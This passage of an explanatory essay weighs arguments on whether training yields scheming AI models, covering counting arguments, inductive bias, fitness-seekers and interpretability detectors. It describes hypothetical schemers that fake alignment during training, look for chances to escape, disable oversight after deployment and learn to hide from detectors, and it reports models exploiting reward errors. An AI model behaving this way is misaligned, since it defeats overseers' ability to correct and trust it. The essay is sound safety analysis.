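Carlsmith doesn't accept the fourth step as it stands, because it seems to treat gradient descent as a random draw from a list of goals. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is a poor guide to where someone who prefers Mexican food will eat. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument. He thinks so many goals lead to scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal. His gut estimate of the probability of scheming is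 about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation and has been through standard training on varied, long tasks.

He also distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect the outcome. It could contribute to reward, since a simpler goal takes up fewer weights and leaves more for earning reward. Or it could be an extra criterion that makes gradient descent favour simpler models even among those with equal reward. In Bayesian terms, contributions to reward affect the likelihood, while extra criteria belong to the learner's prior. The washing-out objection can work only through contributions to reward.

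### A hundred bits of selection

Carlsmith himself gives the best numbers for the objection. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that earns a high reward, a ratio he made up. A random draw would then almost certainly produce a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may have more than a million.

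Carlsmith compares this with Mark Xu's 2021 point that strong evidence is common. Hardly anyone is named Joseph Carlsmith, so a stranger who meets Carlsmith should start with a tiny probability that this is his name. Yet the stranger becomes confident of it once Carlsmith introduces himself.

When someone introduces themselves as "Joseph Carlsmith", the introduction is strong evidence of their name because people with other names almost never say that. If every guest at a party had agreed to give that name, hearing it would not help a stranger identify the real Carlsmith. Schemers resemble those guests, since they try to earn the reward that a model with the intended goal would earn.

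Halving the number of models therefore lowers the odds of a schemer only if it removes a larger share of schemers than of non-schemers. A step that eliminates half the schemers and no non-schemers halves the odds. If each step eliminates half of both groups, the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to one, even after a million steps. The count in the argument's third step also already includes only models that earn a high reward, so an objector can't use selection for high reward again to reduce it.

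Carlsmith's claim is more careful than the objection. His example shows how easily training could avoid schemers if something made non-schemers preferable. He then looks for what that something could be.

### What scheming costs

His most promising candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer has to work out that a high reward serves its long-term goal and look for chances to escape or defect. A model that just wants gold coins can use that effort to find them. If this difference lowers the schemer's reward at all, it breaks the tie. The table shows how long it would take to overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one if training worked like Bayesian updating on independent episodes.

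| Average factor per episode in favour of the non-schemer | Episodes needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 1.01 | about 7,000 |
| 1.000001 | about 69 million |
| 1 | No number is enough |

Even a small penalty from gradient descent on the extra reasoning could be enough, and Carlsmith calls the question of its size "fairly key". Developers may be able to increase the penalty, for example by putting models under time pressure or making real escape routes hard to distinguish from traps. A schemer that deliberately does badly on tasks people can check would lose more reward. But a capable schemer might decide once to go along with training and rarely reconsider, in which case the penalty could be close to zero.

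Gradient descent may also fail to correct for a small difference in score between goals. Carlsmith worries that it could reach a schemer's goal early in training and get stuck there, even though another goal would have scored slightly better.

Nor does the evidence always accumulate. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog, that this amounts to Bayesian inference with the reward as evidence. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal end point of training for any two responses is

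final odds = pretrained odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Equal rewards leave the pretrained odds unchanged. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 shifts them by only about 10%, however long training lasts.

In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger cited *Sleeper Agents*, the closest thing to a direct test of whether training removes deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning tended to disappear in small models but not in large ones. Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea that training would naturally remove such reasoning, then conceded that "disprove" might be too strong. A critic objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, so the result might not apply to deception that a model adopts as a means to some other goal. The experiments show that deceptive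 reasoning can survive further training, but not how much it reduces reward or how likely it is to arise.

### Counting functions

If schemers and non-schemers perform equally well in training, the final odds equal the learner's prior odds. Carlsmith's 2¹⁰⁰ is an observer's count of goals, which matches the learner's prior odds only if gradient descent is equally likely to reach every goal on the list. If gradient descent were 2¹¹⁰ times as likely to reach the one non-schemer goal as any particular schemer goal, a non-schemer would be about 1,000 times as likely as a schemer. So the inductive bias decides the outcome when performance is tied, but the tie doesn't show which goal the bias favours.

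Belrose and Pope argue that the count is no evidence. In their parody, networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to overfit and we should expect networks to do so.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Only a minuscule share of these get even half of the other problems right, yet networks learn to generalize on this task. Networks can also represent bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These were usually close in weight space to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

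Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, we could count the six faces or the continuous range of orientations, but treating all orientations as equally likely would be wrong because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give spontaneous scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less.

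The addition example is a strong reply both to the view that gradient descent is a random draw and to the washing-out objection. An astronomical number of functions fit the 992 problems equally well, so something other than the data must have favoured addition. Someone who uses the example to dismiss the counting argument can't also claim that inductive bias is irrelevant.

In his reply, Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability before they had any evidence about networks, and he doesn't think this would have been unreasonable. By analogy, learning that Bob chose golf in a city full of cinemas tells us little about which restaurant he chose. We have learned that gradient descent favours some property of functions that generalize, but this counts against schemers only if they lack that property. If the property is consistency between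 training and new data, a schemer may well have it, since it pursues the same long-term goal throughout. If it is simplicity, schemers might even have more of it. Carlsmith would rather see direct evidence about the inductive bias than more debate about indifference.

Belrose and Pope briefly offer reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They also argue that deep networks resemble collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. One commenter replied that systems built on language models already reason in long chains and can change their behaviour dramatically when given a different prompt. Belrose and Pope's points are reasonable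 grounds for doubting that schemers are the default, but they don't come close to justifying an estimate of 0.1% for the chance of scheming.

### Counting programs

Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things, and that he would count programs, giving longer ones less weight. This weighting arises if we generate an endless string of random bits and run it as a program. If a program needs only its first 100 bits, any bits can follow them, so a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all strings run it.

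Suppose a rule that generalizes takes 100 bits, while memorizing the data takes 200 bits plus extra bits to determine the answers on new inputs. There are many memorizing programs, one for each way of filling in the extra bits, but together they make up only 2⁻²⁰⁰ of all strings, because the extra bits divide that share among them. The generalizing rule makes up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all strings, so generalization is far more likely under this count, as it is in real networks.

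Hubinger then applies the method to scheming. He assumes that schemers and aligned models need the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, so they differ only in their goals. An aligned goal takes *a* bits to specify. A schemer's goal takes *l* bits to make it long-term and another *b* bits to say what it is. For example, *a* could be 30, *l* 20 and *b* 40.

| | Bits needed | Share of strings |
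|---|---|---|
| The aligned goal | 30 | 2⁻³⁰ |
| One particular schemer's goal | 60 | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| All schemers' goals together | 20 | 2⁻²⁰ |

In this example, the aligned goal is far simpler than any one schemer's goal, but schemers as a group are about 1,000 times as probable. This assumes that l is smaller than a and that practically every way of filling in the last 40 bits produces a goal that leads to scheming.

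It also depends on there being only one suitable non-schemer goal, as another commenter pointed out. Many goals might track reward closely enough to earn just as much, and some of these could be safe without being perfectly aligned. If there were 4,096 non-schemer goals of 30 bits each, they would together be four times as probable as the schemers. Hubinger agreed that such assumptions complicate matters and said he had chosen the simplest version to show that counting arguments can be consistent with how networks generalize.

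One of the essay's authors replied that weighting programs by length isn't indifference, since it gives exponentially more probability to short programs. Hubinger answered that this weighting follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The author's more damaging objection was that gradient descent doesn't work like this. The formal theory describes an idealized learner that no physical computer could run, and the author saw no reason to expect its conclusions to hold for neural networks. Hubinger accepted that the inductive bias of real networks isn't purely a preference for short programs, but he thought a formal model helps prevent mistakes in reasoning. Another critic thought the symbols only made vague intuitions harder to examine.

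Carlsmith points out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and he expects any simplicity advantage for schemers to be very small. A model that already understands honesty or reward can pursue it by pointing to the existing concept instead of storing it again. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer would take about 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, choosing the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

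Whether saving 50 bits matters depends on which of Carlsmith's two frames is correct. If simplicity only contributes to reward, 50 spare weights in a trillion make practically no difference. But if simplicity is an extra criterion with Hubinger's weighting, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith also notes that selecting very strongly for simple goals has an odd consequence. If maximizing hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even training focused entirely on gold coins should produce a model whose goal is to maximize hydrogen. He doubts this would happen, partly because the argument ignores the path that training takes.

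### Motives that selection leaves tied

More recent work tends to start from the premise that training data may not single out one goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that several goals can be consistent with the training rewards and that inductive biases determine which one generalizes. It rates the chance that a system learns an undesirable long-term goal this way as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

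Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, try to predict motives by combining selection with priors. Their behavioural selection model asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three kinds that do about equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to influence the deployed system's behaviour, for its own sake.
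- *Schemers* want that influence in order to achieve something later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and passing tests, that happen to add up to the behaviour training rewards.

Implicit priors, as Mallen calls them, then determine which kind emerges. He suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge, because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer also needs a mechanism to stop it seeking reward once that no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never uses this mechanism, so it may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker, much as weight decay shrinks a difference between weights that the data don't constrain. If this happens, schemers lose because of an extra criterion rather than lower reward.

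The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the distinction matters even though all three kinds behave alike in training. After deployment, a system that wants long-term power might disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection on its motives, which could be the dominant influence.

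The evidence about what the prior favours is mixed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that pretraining on human writing teaches models concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Mallen tentatively thinks that if more than 90% of training compute goes to rewarding outcomes, models will exploit most errors in the reward. Redwood Research has since reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit such errors because doing so raises their score. This is most consistent with fitness-seeking, but a schemer would also want a high score during training.

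Even if training produces a fairly harmless motive, that motive may not last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seeking could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, for example through context that copies of a system share.

### Do ties matter if the goals never diverge?

Belrose and Pope also argue that training doesn't need to break ties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. If the dots it meets are usually flies, natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner goal to discover. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

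This is right if every situation a system will face resembles its training. But even if a system has no precise inner goals, different patterns of behaviour can fit its training equally well, as they did in CoinRun until the researchers moved the coin. Belrose and Pope themselves call it a major open question which patterns will be more influential in unfamiliar situations.

Several readers objected to the phrase "likely to encounter". One argued that selection acts only on situations in the training distribution. An author replied that the shift from training to use is usually mild, that developers keep retraining on data from deployment, and that small differences matter only to someone who already believes the model is scheming. The reader answered with the example of a classifier trained on photos where tanks appear only in daytime and empty forests only at night. We can reasonably worry,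 without believing the classifier is scheming, that it has learned to detect daylight.

Another reader brought up birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Evolution shaped people who reproduced successfully in ancestral conditions, but many people now choose to have few children or none. An author replied that the modern world isn't a relevant scenario for evolution. That may be so, but people did encounter it, and developers need their systems to behave well in the scenarios that actually arise.

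How often the goals diverge also matters. If a real chance to seize power comes up once in a billion interactions, ten million training episodes will probably include none, while ten billion interactions after deployment would include about ten. Retraining could correct the system afterwards if the damage were small enough to repair. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the main difficulty with catastrophic actions is making sure that AIs reject them when nobody can safely test this directly.

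Developers can stage such opportunities, but a schemer that suspects a test will behave well, so these cases too fail to distinguish it from a well-behaved model. *Fitness-Seekers* proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training in an isolated container. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about its current reward should accept and set the reward to the maximum. A schemer that expects developers to reject it for doing the same has a reason to decline, as a well-behaved model would.

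### Looking inside the network

Two networks can behave identically in training and still differ internally, so inspecting their weights or activations could distinguish them when their training behaviour can't. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists "transparency tools" alongside the study of behaviour as a way to understand and control motives. Belrose and Pope complained that claims about hidden motives are unfalsifiable, but a commenter replied that this would be true only if such tools never became good enough to test them.

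Suppose a detector flags 90% of schemers and 1% of other models. A clean result multiplies the odds that a model is not a schemer by 0.99/0.10 = 9.9. Someone who started with Carlsmith's 25% probability of scheming would lower it to about 3%. Someone who literally accepted odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one in favour of scheming would need about 30 independent clean results to reach even odds.

But nobody can measure a detector's error rates on natural schemers without already having some to test it on. Researchers could test it on models deliberately trained to scheme, but it might respond to traces of that training. If they are unsure how a clean result relates to scheming, they face the same problem as Fay and Gil, who disagreed about how reliable the studies were. Readings of a network's internals also have to be interpreted, and Armstrong and Mindermann's point that goals can't be inferred without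 assumptions about how an agent plans may apply there too.

The detector changes the observer's beliefs but not what gradient descent has already learned. Developers can discard models it flags. They can also train against it, but then a model that hides its scheming from the detector does as well as one that isn't scheming. If schemers pass as often as other models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the detector no longer helps distinguish them. *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar warning about training against other signs of misalignment and recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training.
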